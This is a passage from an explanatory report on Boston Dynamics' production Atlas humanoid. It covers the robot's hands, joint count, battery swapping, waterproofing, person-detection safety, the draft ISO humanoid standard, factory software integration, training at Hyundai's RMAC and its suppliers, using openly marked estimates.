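CBS News reported that the Atlas prototype used Nvidia chips, and The Decoder reported the same of the production robot, but neither named the chip model. Boston Dynamics' specification sheet doesn't list a processor, so Kuzio's comparison with a desktop is the best available description of the computer's speed.

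Bollini said everything Atlas needs to stay safe and control its body runs on board. A robot that can fall over in a second or so can't wait for a reply from a distant server. If the Wi-Fi failed, he expected Atlas to walk back to its dock and report the fault over the dock's wired connection, but he said it probably couldn't start the next handling task. That may be because it would have no new instructions, or because some of the AI for handling objects runs on other computers.

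The network that controlled the prototype was small enough to run on board. Its 450 million parameters would take up 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. However, Bollini expects larger models, and Kuzio joked that his software colleagues wouldn't say they had enough computing power for a long time.

Kuzio expected at least two more versions of the head after the fifth, so the head on the static model at CES may differ from the one customers receive, especially on the inside.

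### The prototype's three digits

The electric prototype had three digits on each hand. Scott Kuindersma showed CBS News how one of them could swing round to face the other two like a thumb, so that the hand could pinch something small. When all three worked as fingers, they could spread wide around a large object.

Each hand had seven motors. heise online's *Three-finger gripper* reports two for each digit and one more to rotate the thumb. The fingertips had touch sensors and the palm had cameras, which could presumably see objects that the hand blocked from the head's view. Karl Price, a mechanical engineer who worked on the gripper, told Boston Dynamics that the gripper could detect when it had dropped something or was losing its grip.

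Price said three digits allowed a variety of grips while limiting the number of parts that could fail. The hand had to hold heavy objects and survive knocks against a table or the robot falling on it. According to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, an earlier gripper worked much of the time but tended to fail with extended use.

Touch sensing is important because the right grip force varies so much between objects. If a hand presses on an object from two sides, and friction on each side can support half the force applied there, each side has to press with about 0.6 newtons to hold a 60-gram egg. For a 20 kg part, the production robot's one-handed limit, each side would need 196 newtons, more than 300 times as much. Putting the fingers under such a part or hooking them through it would take much less squeezing. Price gave an example from car assembly, a heavy panel that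 the robot must hold firmly without scratching.

The force is also difficult to teach. An operator wearing a headset can show the robot where to put its fingers, but Kuindersma told CBS News that controlling how hard the fingers press was still a challenge.

### The production robot's hand

The production Atlas has four digits on each hand. Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, reported "a new four-fingered hand" when the companies presented the robot in January. The specification sheet adds only that the fingers and palm can sense touch.

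Boston Dynamics described a four-digit hand in much more detail in October 2026. The company says the hand has 13 degrees of freedom (four in the thumb and three in each of the other digits) and touch sensors on the fingertips and palm. It is slightly larger than an average human hand, and its fingers spread much further apart.

This hand is probably the one on the January robot, or a similar design. The number of digits and the location of the touch sensors match, and its 13 joints fit the published total of 56 far better than the prototype's seven. But the company called it a new generation in October, so some details may have changed since January.

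A fourth digit makes it easier to turn an object within the hand, which requires the robot to move one fingertip to a new spot while the others keep hold. If the hand had three digits, only two would remain in contact during this move, and the object could swing about the line between them, like a ruler pinched between finger and thumb. With four, three fingertips can hold the object steady. The extra digit also allows Atlas to grip a drill or welding torch while pressing its button.

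The engineers left out a little finger after an experiment on themselves. For a day, staff fastened their little fingers to their ring fingers and noted what they could no longer do. They concluded that another digit wasn't worth three more actuators on each hand. The test showed the loss of dexterity but not of strength, since a little finger tied to its neighbour can't move independently but still strengthens the grip. This may not matter much for Atlas, because its designers can choose how strong to make the remaining fingers.

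Cost was another reason to leave out the little finger, which would have raised the number of actuators in each hand from 13 to 16. The Asia Business Daily puts the gripper at about 20 per cent of the cost of materials for a humanoid's hardware.

The actuators are in the finger joints, and technicians can replace them as modules. Most of the muscles that bend a person's fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons, which keeps the fingers slim. Motors in the joints make the fingers bulkier but avoid cables that can stretch or snap. These motors should also be easier to simulate, for the same reason as the rotary actuators in the limbs. The company had already begun training the hand by trial and error in simulation and had made its first attempts to transfer the results to the real hand.

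It is unclear whether the same hand fits both arms. The prototype's left and right grippers were mirror images. If the production version's are too, a factory could stock one kind of spare arm but would need two kinds of spare hand.

### Accounting for the 56 degrees of freedom

Boston Dynamics gives only the total of 56 joints, so any breakdown is an inference. Thorne's offhand count of 23 main actuators leaves 33 joints, but two 13-joint hands and a two-joint neck account for only 28. The other five could be smaller joints elsewhere, perhaps in the wrists, or Thorne's count may be slightly low.

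The Asia Business Daily reported in March 2026 that Hyundai Mobis would supply all 31 actuators for each Atlas. These are probably the actuators outside the hands, because a robot with 56 degrees of freedom needs more than 31 motors and the newspaper listed the gripper as a separate component still under discussion.

The table assumes arms with seven joints and legs with six, the most likely arrangement on the prototype, and compares two possible trunks.

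| Part of the robot | Two-joint trunk | Three-joint trunk |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, 13 each | 26 | 26 |
| Neck | 2 | 2 |
| Arms, 7 each | 14 | 14 |
| Legs, 6 each | 12 | 12 |
| Trunk | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 57 |
| Total without the hands | 30 | 31 |

A two-joint trunk matches the official total and a three-joint trunk matches the newspaper's number of actuators, but neither matches both. One of the published figures may be off by one, or the hand may have gained a joint between January and October. Even so, the hands almost certainly account for nearly half of the 56 joints. If they had only seven each, as on the prototype, the rest of the robot would need 42, far more than two arms, two legs, a trunk and a neck are likely to have.

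If the prototype's count of 50 included the six numbers for the position and orientation of its whole body, and the production robot's 56 does not, the number of joints rose from 44 to 56. The new hands add 12 joints, which would account for the whole increase.

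## Features meant for factory use

Hyundai wants Atlas to eventually work in general assembly, where people fit parts to cars on a line that hardly ever stops. Chris Thorne said in the Boston Dynamics hardware webinar that this made running time one of the main requirements for the production robot. His team considered an internal battery that the robot would recharge quickly between jobs, but rejected it because a fleet of fast-charging robots would need a great deal of power. Atlas changes its own batteries instead.

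### Batteries and swapping

Boston Dynamics doesn't publish the battery capacity, but the charger's specifications allow a rough estimate. The charging station runs on 110 volts, with 220 as an option, and a charge takes 1.5 hours. If the station uses one ordinary American outlet and draws 12 amps, the usual limit for a continuous load on a 15-amp circuit, it takes in 110 × 12 = 1,320 watts, or about 2 kilowatt-hours in 1.5 hours. If a tenth of that is lost as heat, about 1.8 kilowatt-hours reach the batteries.

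If this is a full charge for the whole robot, Atlas uses about 450 watts on average in typical work and 900 watts with heavy lifting. The 2015 hydraulic Atlas averaged about 3,700 watts. The 450-watt estimate may be too low, because the computer in the new robot's head might use 300 watts, leaving only 150 to move the body. The station may also charge each battery from a separate circuit, which would double both estimates for the new robot.

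Even the lower estimate helps explain why Thorne's team gave up on fast charging. Delivering the same energy in ten minutes would take about 12 kilowatts, as much as nine of those outlets supply. If 24 robots started a shift together with full batteries, they would all run low at about the same time and could draw 286 kilowatts between them. Slow chargers for 24 sets of spare batteries would draw at most 32 kilowatts. A factory could stagger the fast charging, but each robot would still stand idle for ten minutes every four hours, or 4 per cent of its time.

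Atlas carries two batteries on the outside of its body, within reach of its hands. It can run on one while it replaces the other, then swap the second the same way. It needs power throughout because, unlike a wheeled robot, it can't stay standing when switched off. The batteries should be light enough for it to handle easily. At 180 watt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for lithium-ion packs, their combined 1.8 kilowatt-hours would weigh about 10 kg, or 5 kg each.

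Boston Dynamics' specification sheet lists a swap time of three minutes. Aya Durbin gave a more cautious figure of five minutes in her June 2026 interview with the Association for Advancing Automation. She may have included the walk to and from the station, which would account for the difference if it took a minute each way.

| Time per swap | Working time lost, typical use (every 4 hours) | Working time lost, heavy lifting (every 2 hours) |
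|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 5 minutes | 2.0% | 4.0% |

These losses are small, and the slow charger can keep up, since a 1.5-hour charge leaves half an hour to spare in each two-hour interval. In typical use, one charging position could serve two robots, because it would be busy for only three hours out of every four.

The batteries may wear out sooner than the robot. Mario Bollini said that Atlas should run continuously for at least three years, which means about 6,500 battery swaps at one every four hours. If each robot has two sets of batteries, each set goes through about 3,250 charges, and heavy lifting would nearly double that. Many lithium-ion cells lose a fifth of their capacity well before 3,250 charges, although some types last longer. Boston Dynamics claims in its launch post that the charging system "maximizes battery life span" but doesn't say how many charges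 a battery should survive. A buyer should probably budget for replacements.

It is also unclear how well the swap works in practice. *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Robot Can Change Its Own Battery* (Gonzales, 2026) reported in August that the production robot could do it in under three minutes. That time came from the specification sheet, so the article repeated the January promise and did not report a new test. A useful test would cover hundreds of swaps, because a robot that drops a battery or fails to seat it properly needs a person to help. If one swap in a hundred failed, a fleet of 24 robots would have between one and two failures a day.

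### Water, dust and temperature

Atlas has an IP67 (ingress protection) rating. The 6 means that no dust gets in, and the 7 means that the enclosure can survive a short time under water, normally 30 minutes. In the standard test, the lowest point of a small enclosure is a metre below the surface. An enclosure taller than 85 cm must have 15 cm of water above its top, so a standing Atlas would need a tank more than 2 m deep. Boston Dynamics may have tested the head and limbs separately, but it does not explain how it arrived at the rating.

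The digits 5 and 6 refer to separate tests with water jets. In the stronger test, a 12.5 mm nozzle sprays the enclosure with 100 litres of water a minute. The water leaves the nozzle at nearly 14 metres per second and can exert about 0.9 bar where it hits. Still water at a depth of one metre exerts only about 0.1 bar, and it presses evenly on the whole surface instead of pushing at the edge of a seal. An IP67 rating therefore doesn't imply that a product can withstand jets. Manufacturers whose products pass both tests usually give both ratings, as in IP66/IP67.

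Boston Dynamics says in its launch post that customers can spray Atlas or wipe it down. A light spray from a bottle should be harmless, since the robot's IP67 rating covers immersion. The rating does not cover pressure washing, and the company does not specify a pressure, distance or water temperature for spraying. Durbin named food and beverage manufacturing as one of her target industries. Many food plants clean their equipment with hot, high-pressure water, so they would need a stronger assurance than IP67.

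Atlas's IP67 rating covers water but not the oils, coolants and detergents in a factory, some of which attack rubber seals. A hard fall could also damage a seal. Changing a battery exposes electrical contacts that the battery normally covers, and Boston Dynamics doesn't say whether Atlas remains watertight during a swap. The December 2025 specification sheet already listed the rating, but the engineers were still revising the waterproof head in March 2026. It is safer to treat IP67 as a design requirement until the final version has passed the tests.

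Dust can collect on the outside of the robot even if it stays out of the electronics. A layer of dust or grease on the cooling fins would trap heat, so easy cleaning helps with cooling as well as appearance, especially near the robot's upper temperature limit.

Atlas is rated for temperatures from −20 to 40°C, which just includes a typical frozen-food warehouse at about −18°C. Charging ordinary lithium-ion batteries below freezing damages them, so the charging station would have to be somewhere warmer or heat the batteries first. If the station were outside the freezer, Atlas would have to leave every few hours to charge, and moisture from the warmer air would condense on its cold surfaces.

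### Detecting people

In the Boston Dynamics webinar of 22 July 2026 on how people and robots work together, Bollini said that customers choose a humanoid mainly for its flexibility, which they lose if they have to bolt fences to the floor and rearrange the workplace around the robot. Boston Dynamics therefore uses fenceless guarding, in which the robot detects people and pauses when they come too close.

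Bollini said that when someone comes within 2 m, Atlas turns its head towards them, blinks its light and probably pauses, and that within 1 m it starts to make itself safe. It may slowly lower itself, put down its load or stand still, depending on what it is doing and how close the person is. The company also recommends keeping 2 m away from the much smaller Spot. Bollini called the boundaries for Atlas deliberately conservative and expects to relax them over time.

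The distances depend on how long the robot takes to stop. Designers of machine guards commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone who crosses the 2 m boundary reaches the inner boundary after 0.63 seconds and the robot after 1.25 seconds.

Suppose a person 2 m away walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to recognize them and another 0.4 to bring its arms to rest. By then the person has walked 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 m and is 0.88 m from the robot. That is about the length of an outstretched arm, so an arm pointing at them would almost reach them. If recognition and stopping took one second in total, the person would be only 40 cm away.

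The margin shrinks further if Atlas is also walking towards the person. At 1 metre per second, it would bring their closing speed to 2.6 metres per second, and they would meet in 0.77 seconds. The outer boundary doesn't help at blind corners. If somebody steps out from behind a rack 1 metre away, the robot's cameras couldn't have seen them cross it.

Boston Dynamics did not give a stopping time in the webinar or the specification sheet, so customers cannot check whether 2 m is enough for the fastest movements. The company could also slow those movements whenever a person is nearby, as some makers of factory arms do, but Bollini mentioned only a pause.

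Some rivals also use sensors and controls outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a partnership between Agility, an American maker of humanoids, and FORT Robotics, a machine-safety specialist. A supervisor can carry a pendant that stops Agility's Digit 5 at once, and other equipment detects things the robot's own sensors can't. A ceiling camera, for example, can cover both sides of a blind corner. But the customer has to install it, which reduces the advantage of a robot that needs no fixed safety equipment. Digit 5 is not due to ship until 2027, so it doesn't yet provide evidence about which method works better.

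Padding and handles protect people when they touch the robot. Padding reduces the force of an impact by spreading the stop over a longer distance. If part of an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg hits someone at 1 metre per second, it carries 2.5 joules of energy. Stopping it over 2 mm takes an average force of 1,250 newtons, compared with 125 newtons over 2 cm. The handles on the back are mainly for moving the robot with its power off, and they let people keep their hands away from the hot fins and the joints.

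In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports a broader objection from Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data. Cass argues that if a robot has to rely on avoiding a collision at the last moment, its decision-making has already gone wrong. Developers of self-driving cars have spent more than a decade and billions of dollars learning from rare events, and Cass thinks humanoid makers are about ten years behind them.

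His company stands to profit if robot makers buy more data, and his most vivid example is a home full of children, pets and clutter. A factory is more orderly, and its workers can get safety training. Still, Boston Dynamics says it borrowed practices from self-driving cars to build its detection system, so the comparison is fair. A system that misses one person in a thousand could perform perfectly in every demonstration. If 100 people a day came near each robot, a fleet of 20 would miss two people a day.

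### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Unlike a fixed factory arm, Atlas can't simply cut its power and lock its brakes in an emergency. If its legs lost power while it was standing, its knees and ankles would give way. If the joints locked while its weight was off-centre, it would topple.

A 90 kg robot with its centre of mass 1 m above the floor would release about 880 joules in a fall, as much as a 45 kg sack dropped from 2 m. Padding that makes a slow arm harmless would do little to soften that impact. Atlas is 1.9 m tall, so if it fell it could hit anyone standing within about that distance, or slightly further away if its arms were raised. The present 2 m boundary keeps people just outside this area in most cases. However quickly the arms can stop, Boston Dynamics will have to show that a fall is extremely unlikely if it lets people work closer.

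The safest posture is probably one that Atlas can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling with a large area of its body on the floor. Lowering its centre of mass from 1 m to 0.5 m also halves the energy of any remaining fall. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's latest robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling by default gets the robot into a stable position early but interrupts the work for longer than standing still would.

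Atlas may stand still instead, which is quicker but leaves the person beside a machine that needs its motors and software to stay upright. Carrying a heavy part complicates the choice, because if Atlas suddenly dropped it, the robot would have to correct its backward lean at once, and the part could land on someone's foot. Putting the part down first is gentler but takes time.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, which specify what a machine should do when it loses permission to continue. This seems particularly useful for a humanoid, because a robot standing empty-handed needs a different response from one in mid-stride with a 30 kg part. Bollini's account suggests that Boston Dynamics is taking this approach, but the company has not published its list of states.

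Workers can also stop Atlas with an emergency button on its back or with stop buttons on the handheld controller and in the Orbit software. Bollini didn't explain whether the emergency button cuts the power immediately or lets the robot get down first. To reach that button, a worker has to step well inside the 1 m boundary. The robot would normally have paused by then, but the worker may need the button because the detection has failed.

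The stop button in Orbit avoids that danger, but it presumably needs a network connection, so it probably wouldn't work if Atlas lost Wi-Fi and was walking back to its dock. The company is also testing spoken commands and gestures, such as crossed arms. Bollini does not want customers to rely on them for safety, because it is very hard to guarantee that a robot will hear somebody shout "stop" in a loud factory.

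### The safety standard

Bollini said his company had built a team to develop "a certifiably safe person detection system". This does not mean the system has been certified. A testing organization could assess it under general standards for safety-related controls, but could not certify the whole robot against the main standard for robots like Atlas, which is still a draft.

In its proposal for the new standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explained that three existing standards leave a gap for humanoids in factories. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 13482 covers robots used outside industry.

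The new document, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. On 21 June 2025, ISO had the document at stage 20.60, as a working draft. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it at stage 30.20, which means the responsible committee was reviewing a draft.

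The draft standard must still go from the committee to a wider round of comments and votes before final approval, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot-parts maker that belongs to the working group. Novanta gives a three-year schedule starting in July 2025, so publication would come in about mid-2028 if there are no delays. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists a parallel project, begun on 9 January 2026, to adopt the text in Europe.

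Boston Dynamics plans its first tests of Atlas outside the Hyundai group in 2027 and customer pilots in 2028. In October 2026, Koetsier wrote that humanoids would probably be working outside safety cages within 18 months, but that the rules were far from ready. Early customers will therefore have to assess the risks largely on their own, with help from the manufacturer.

Part 1 covers only the robot itself, so publishing it would still leave some questions open. A robot that is safe on an open floor can be dangerous beside a press or a moving conveyor. A future Part 2, on integrating the robot into a particular workplace, will cover such combinations.

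Part 1 also excludes several uses that Boston Dynamics might want for Atlas. The draft does not cover hazards from extreme climates or freezer work, so an Atlas working at −20°C could be within its own specifications but not covered by the standard. It also excludes special hygiene requirements, which matter to food plants, and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. Atlas is presumably covered because it can walk autonomously, but it is less clear how the standard would treat the robot while somebody is driving it.

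### What the pauses cost

Pausing for passersby could reduce output more than battery swaps do. A person walking past in a straight line, 1.5 m from the robot at the closest point, would cover 2.65 m inside the 2 m boundary, which takes about 1.7 seconds. If Atlas needs another three seconds to check that the way is clear and restart, each pass would stop work for almost five seconds.

Ten such passes an hour would take up 1.3 per cent of the working time, about as much as the battery swaps, and sixty would take up almost 8 per cent. Coming within 1 m would interrupt work for longer. If the robot then takes 30 seconds to lower itself and get up again, ten visits an hour would take up another 8 per cent. The three seconds and the 30 seconds are guesses, because Boston Dynamics publishes neither restart times nor measurements of lost output.

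Under the present rules, Atlas can't work at all if someone is always at a workstation 1.5 m away, so a person who stays nearby is a bigger problem than one who passes. People in general assembly often stand that close together, so Hyundai's long-term plan depends on a smaller boundary. Bollini said the hardware for this was already in place and that the company could add more sophisticated software later. Until that software exists, Atlas is better suited to jobs at the edge of the assembly line than to jobs on it.

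Part sequencing is a sensible place to start because few people work among the containers and dollies. But a person or machine still has to bring full containers and take the dollies away. If a worker spends 30 seconds beside the robot every 20 minutes, the robot loses 2.5 per cent of its working time to those visits alone.

A plant could reduce the losses by moving its walkways at least 2 m from the robot, which would leave a circle of 12.6 square metres around each Atlas. A fence could enclose a smaller area, because it physically keeps people out and can stand just beyond the robot's reach. Fenceless guarding therefore doesn't necessarily save floor space, but it lets people cross the space when they need to and lets the plant move the robot to another job without dismantling anything.

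### Orbit and the factory's computers

Atlas needs information on which part to move and where to put it. Orbit, Boston Dynamics' software for managing fleets of robots, is meant to connect Atlas to a factory's manufacturing execution system (MES) and warehouse management system (WMS). The MES tracks what the factory is building and in what order, and the WMS records what is in stock and where it is.

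If a car needs a silver roof rack, the MES has the car's place in the production order and the WMS has the location of the silver racks. Orbit can use this information to instruct Atlas to take a rack from a certain container and put it in the second slot of a dolly. Durbin gave this type of instruction as an example of what a customer's system would send. When Atlas finishes, the result has to go back to the factory's systems so that the stock count is right and nobody sends a second robot for the same part.

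Barcodes and radio (RFID) tags help prevent mistakes. If a supplier puts black racks in the container for silver ones, the location in the WMS is correct but the part is wrong. Scanning the barcode would reveal the error before the rack reached the line. An RFID tag doesn't have to face the reader, which helps when parts are in a closed box, but the reader may pick up several tags at once. A barcode is therefore often better for identifying the one part in the robot's hand. Boston Dynamics lists both methods in the specification sheet but doesn't say where the readers are or whether they come with the robot.

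Atlas also needs a rule for each case in which information is incomplete. Durbin mentioned empty containers and parts with no barcode. A person who finds an empty container might look in the next aisle or phone the supplier, but without a rule Atlas will stand idle until somebody notices. Durbin admitted that this was not the most glamorous research problem, but customers ask about it because they have seen the company solve it for Spot and Stretch.

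Boston Dynamics said in its January press release that Atlas "easily connects" to these systems. But five months later, Durbin said that a customer's IT department has to build new links to the robot, which takes "months and months of work". She hopes a company will have to do this only once and can then repeat the result at other sites.

Her version is more credible, since she had no reason to make the product sound harder to install. It also qualifies the promise that Atlas can be adapted to a customer's work in less than a day. Even if the robot learns a new movement in an afternoon, the first installation may take months because of the computers around it.

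Orbit already manages Spot and Stretch robots for customers. It can run in the cloud or on a customer's own machines, and it has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which outside auditors examine a company's security controls over a period of time. Spot's record is only partly relevant to Atlas, however. Most customers use Spot to inspect equipment, where a ten-minute delay usually does little harm, but the same delay in sending an order to a sequencing robot could leave an assembly line without parts.

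Boston Dynamics' product page for Atlas shows Orbit with several Atlas robots on the screen, but the text says customers "will be able to" add Atlas to their existing system. The company has described how Atlas should connect to a factory's manufacturing execution system (MES) and has experience with similar connections. It has not published results from a production Atlas taking orders from an MES in a working factory.

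### Three ways to control the robot

Atlas has three operating modes. It can carry out tasks autonomously, or a person can control it with a virtual-reality headset or steer it with a tablet.

Boston Dynamics has demonstrated autonomous work only with the electric prototype, in the October 2025 test that CBS News filmed and at the CES booth. These demonstrations are good evidence for the software, some of which the production robot can use. They are weaker evidence of how reliably the production robot would do the same work, because it is taller and has a new body and different hands.

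The headset is mainly for teaching Atlas skills. Bollini expects customers to teach a skill either by controlling the robot through the headset or by doing the task themselves while a camera records from their point of view. He thinks they will need to do this less often as the robot's AI models improve.

A factory might also use the headset to help a robot that gets stuck. If each robot needed three minutes of help an hour, one operator could look after at most 20 robots, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same time. If each robot needed 30 minutes of help an hour, the factory would need at least one operator for every two robots and would lose most of the labour saving. Boston Dynamics has not published how much help Atlas needs.

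The tablet is simpler and suits jobs such as walking the robot to another part of the building. Bollini also imagined telling Atlas aloud to go to "work cell twelve". Voice control is difficult in a noisy plant, and his colleague Leland Hepler pointed out that if people have to get very close before the robot can hear them, they may have to enter the area that the safety system is meant to keep clear.

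### Copying a task to the whole fleet

Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas has learned a task, the rest of the fleet can receive the skill immediately. This is plausible because learned skills are stored as software, and copying a file to 30 robots takes little longer than copying it to one. If training took a day per robot, copying would save a fleet of 30 a total of 29 days of repeated training.

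Copying the file does not guarantee that every robot will do the task equally well. Lighting and container height may differ between stations, cameras and joints vary slightly between robots, and fingers wear. If a technician spends two hours checking the task at each of 30 stations, the checks take 60 hours, far more than the original training. A careful operator would probably start with one or two robots, because an error in the new software could otherwise stop the whole fleet.

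Hardware changes could cause further difficulty while the design is still developing. A grip Atlas learned with one version of its hand may need more training on the next.

In its history of the robot, Boston Dynamics presents fleet-wide learning as part of what makes Atlas ready for industry. Neither the factory test nor the CES demonstration measured how well one robot performed a skill transferred from another. That would be easy to test once several production robots are working in the same building.

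Customers also have to decide how widely to share their data. Bollini said that all Atlas robots belonging to one customer would share what they learn. Data that goes into Boston Dynamics' core model can improve every customer's robots, but the company can restrict later, specialized training to the customer that supplied the data. The terms depend on the contract. A car-parts maker might let its data help competitors' robots get better at picking up boxes, but not want them to benefit from months of practice on its own products.

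## Testing, suppliers and production plans since January 2026

Several Atlas robots have been training in the same building at Hyundai's Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) in Georgia. RMAC is on the Metaplant site and replicates part of a car factory, so the robots can make mistakes there without stopping a real assembly line. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that RMAC began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September.

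### Training at RMAC

Boston Dynamics filmed some of the work for a documentary it made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studio. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes scenes in which one Atlas bends at the waist in front of a car, grips a wheel and tyre with both arms and lifts them. Robots also carry parts away from a workbench, and two of them move around the same car. According to Lee, they are learning to sequence parts and prepare materials for delivery to the line.

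Researchers stand next to the robots in the film, although Atlas is supposed to pause when anyone comes within 2 m. The team probably relaxed that rule for training, so the film isn't evidence of how well fenceless guarding works.

Boston Dynamics said at the opening that trainers were controlling the robots remotely, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese news report. A clip of Atlas carrying a part at RMAC therefore does not show that it can do so on its own, although the task does test its hands, motors and balance. The accounts of the centre do not give the number of robots there, their error rates or how many tasks they can now do without a trainer.

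In January, Boston Dynamics promised to ship fleets of the production Atlas to RMAC and Google DeepMind "in the coming months". Atlas robots have clearly reached RMAC. They are presumably the production version, because the company promised that version, but Lee and The Korea Daily don't specify.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has received its robots. The reports on RMAC's opening and on Boston Dynamics' later agreement with a chipmaker don't mention those robots. A research laboratory has little reason to announce a delivery, so the lack of news is only weak evidence of a delay.

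Hyundai plans to move RMAC in 2027 to a building on the same site with about ten times the space. Financial News' *30,000 Atlas Units Would Mean 1.4 Trillion Won* (2026) dates this expansion to the end of 2026, but it summarized a stockbroker's note three weeks before Hyundai announced the opening, so 2027 is more likely to be right.

### Soccer and a refrigerator

Boston Dynamics also trained Atlas to play soccer around the time of the World Cup, which began in June 2026. Alberto Rodriguez told Koetsier that the tournament motivated his team, as dancing and parkour had in earlier years, and that such projects force them to get more strength and agility out of the robot.

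Kicking is a demanding test of balance because the robot stands on one foot while it swings the other leg. The swinging leg disturbs its balance more than the ball does. A 0.43 kg ball that leaves the foot at 15 metres per second carries 6.5 kg·m/s of momentum, enough to push a 90 kg robot backwards at about 7 centimetres per second. A 12 kg leg (the mass is a guess) swinging at 3 metres per second carries 36 kg·m/s, more than five times as much, and the rest of the body has to counter that whenever the leg starts or stops. Soccer doesn't test any figure on the specification sheet, which has no entry for speed or agility.

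The May 2026 refrigerator video is more useful because the refrigerator's weight was reported. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* reports that Atlas moved a 23 kg refrigerator onto a table. Rodriguez and his colleagues put the weight of a fridge with its contents at more than 45 kg. The lower figure may be the weight of the empty fridge, since it matches the bottom of the range of loads they had used in simulation.

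A 23 kg load is well within the sustained limit of 30 kg. The 45 kg load is the closest any public demonstration has come to the instant limit of 50 kg. Atlas carried it across a room, so "instant" can apparently mean at least several seconds if the robot holds the load against its body.

The wheel and tyre at RMAC would make a good test of Atlas's sustained lifting limit, because an electric car's wheel with its tyre weighs roughly 20 to 30 kg and an assembly line needs four per car. Boston Dynamics would first have to publish the weight, the number of lifts an hour and how long the robot kept going. None of the demonstrations tests the four-hour battery life, the three-minute battery swap, the temperature range or the IP67 rating.

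### Wheels and the case for legs

In the November experiment with scooter wheels in place of feet, Atlas also balanced on one wheel with its other leg raised, according to The Korea Times. The Robot Report, quoted by Slashdot, says the robot can switch between rolling on flat ground and stepping over obstacles.

The experiment does not weaken Rodriguez's case for legs, which is that legged and wheeled robots need similar numbers of actuators, and that legs give access to stairs and trailers and allow a narrower body. The wheels were attached to two complete legs, so they made the robot no simpler. The experiment shows that a legged robot can gain some of the speed of wheels with one new adapter, but it would be much harder to add legs to a wheeled base.

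The actuator counts matter mainly because of cost. Hyundai Mobis (2026) said in January that actuators make up more than 60 per cent of a humanoid's material cost. If Atlas has 12 actuators in its legs and a wheeled base needs eight, the base saves four of the robot's 23 or so main actuators. If they all cost the same, this would cut the material cost by about 10 per cent (4/23 × 60), though the wheels and wider frame would offset some of the saving, so Rodriguez is right that legs no longer add much to the robot's price.

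How much a factory would gain from rolling depends on how far the robot travels and whether people are nearby. Braking distance rises with the square of speed. A robot that slows at 3 metres per second squared needs 0.375 m to stop from 1.5 metres per second and 1.5 m to stop from twice that speed. Near people, a faster rolling robot would have to lose much of its speed advantage or start braking further away.

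Koetsier asked Rodriguez about a view held by an executive at Apptronik, a rival humanoid maker, that wheels will do most jobs but legs have more potential. Boston Dynamics' products fit that view fairly well. Stretch moves boxes on a wheeled base, while the company wants Atlas to handle a much wider range of work.

A base with four wheels stays upright even when its motors fail. Rodriguez says that balance is "not that difficult anymore", which may be true of a robot in working order. Andy Wu, who built the wheeled Atlas, next wants to study how the control software should respond to a failed actuator. His results could matter more than the spinning jump to a factory choosing between legs and wheels.

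### A first test site outside car making

On 17 November, Boston Dynamics announced that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, would test Atlas at its main sites. The tests will start in early 2027, although The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) describes the robot in its headline as already "deployed" to a semiconductor factory. According to the South Korean report *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스…글로벌파운드리 반도체 팹 투입* (최, 2026), the two companies first want to find suitable tasks and check what performance and safety the work requires. They have not disclosed how many robots will take part.

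In January, Boston Dynamics promised to add customers in early 2027. GlobalFoundries fits that date, but it is only loosely a customer because it is still looking for a use for the robot.

A chip factory would also test how many particles Atlas gives off, which the specification sheet leaves out. The IP67 rating concerns dust getting into the robot, not particles coming off it. Rooms where chips are made have strict limits on particles from machines, and padding, fingertips and sliding parts can all shed them. Atlas could avoid the problem by starting in the "subfab", the level beneath the production floor that holds pumps and other supporting equipment.

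GlobalFoundries already uses two Spot robots in Singapore. Since April they have covered about 900 km and carried out more than 90,000 inspections, with 99 per cent of missions successful. This is good evidence that GlobalFoundries knows how to work with robots, but little evidence of how Atlas would perform, because each Spot averaged only about 2 km a day. An Atlas that moved one part a minute over a 10 m round trip would walk more than 14 km in 24 hours, and would have to pick up or put down a part at each end.

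The Korea Daily also reports that Atlas is in field tests at the Metaplant. This may refer only to the training at RMAC, which is on that site, so the report does not establish that Atlas has joined the factory's daily production.

### Who makes the parts

In late October, South Korean newspapers named the main suppliers for volume production. The list below comes from 이 (2026), *아틀라스 관절 현대모비스, 심장은 삼성SDI·LG엔솔*, and is based on the newspaper's own reporting rather than a company announcement. Hyundai Mobis has separately confirmed its order for the actuators.

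| Part | Reported supplier |
|---|---|
| Actuators | Hyundai Mobis, all of them |
| Batteries | Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution |
| Main camera | Hyundai Mobis |
| Hand cameras | Cammsys and MCNEX |
| Other camera work | Namuga |
| Processor | Nvidia |

The production Atlas apparently has hand cameras, as the electric prototype did, although Boston Dynamics' specification sheet doesn't list them.

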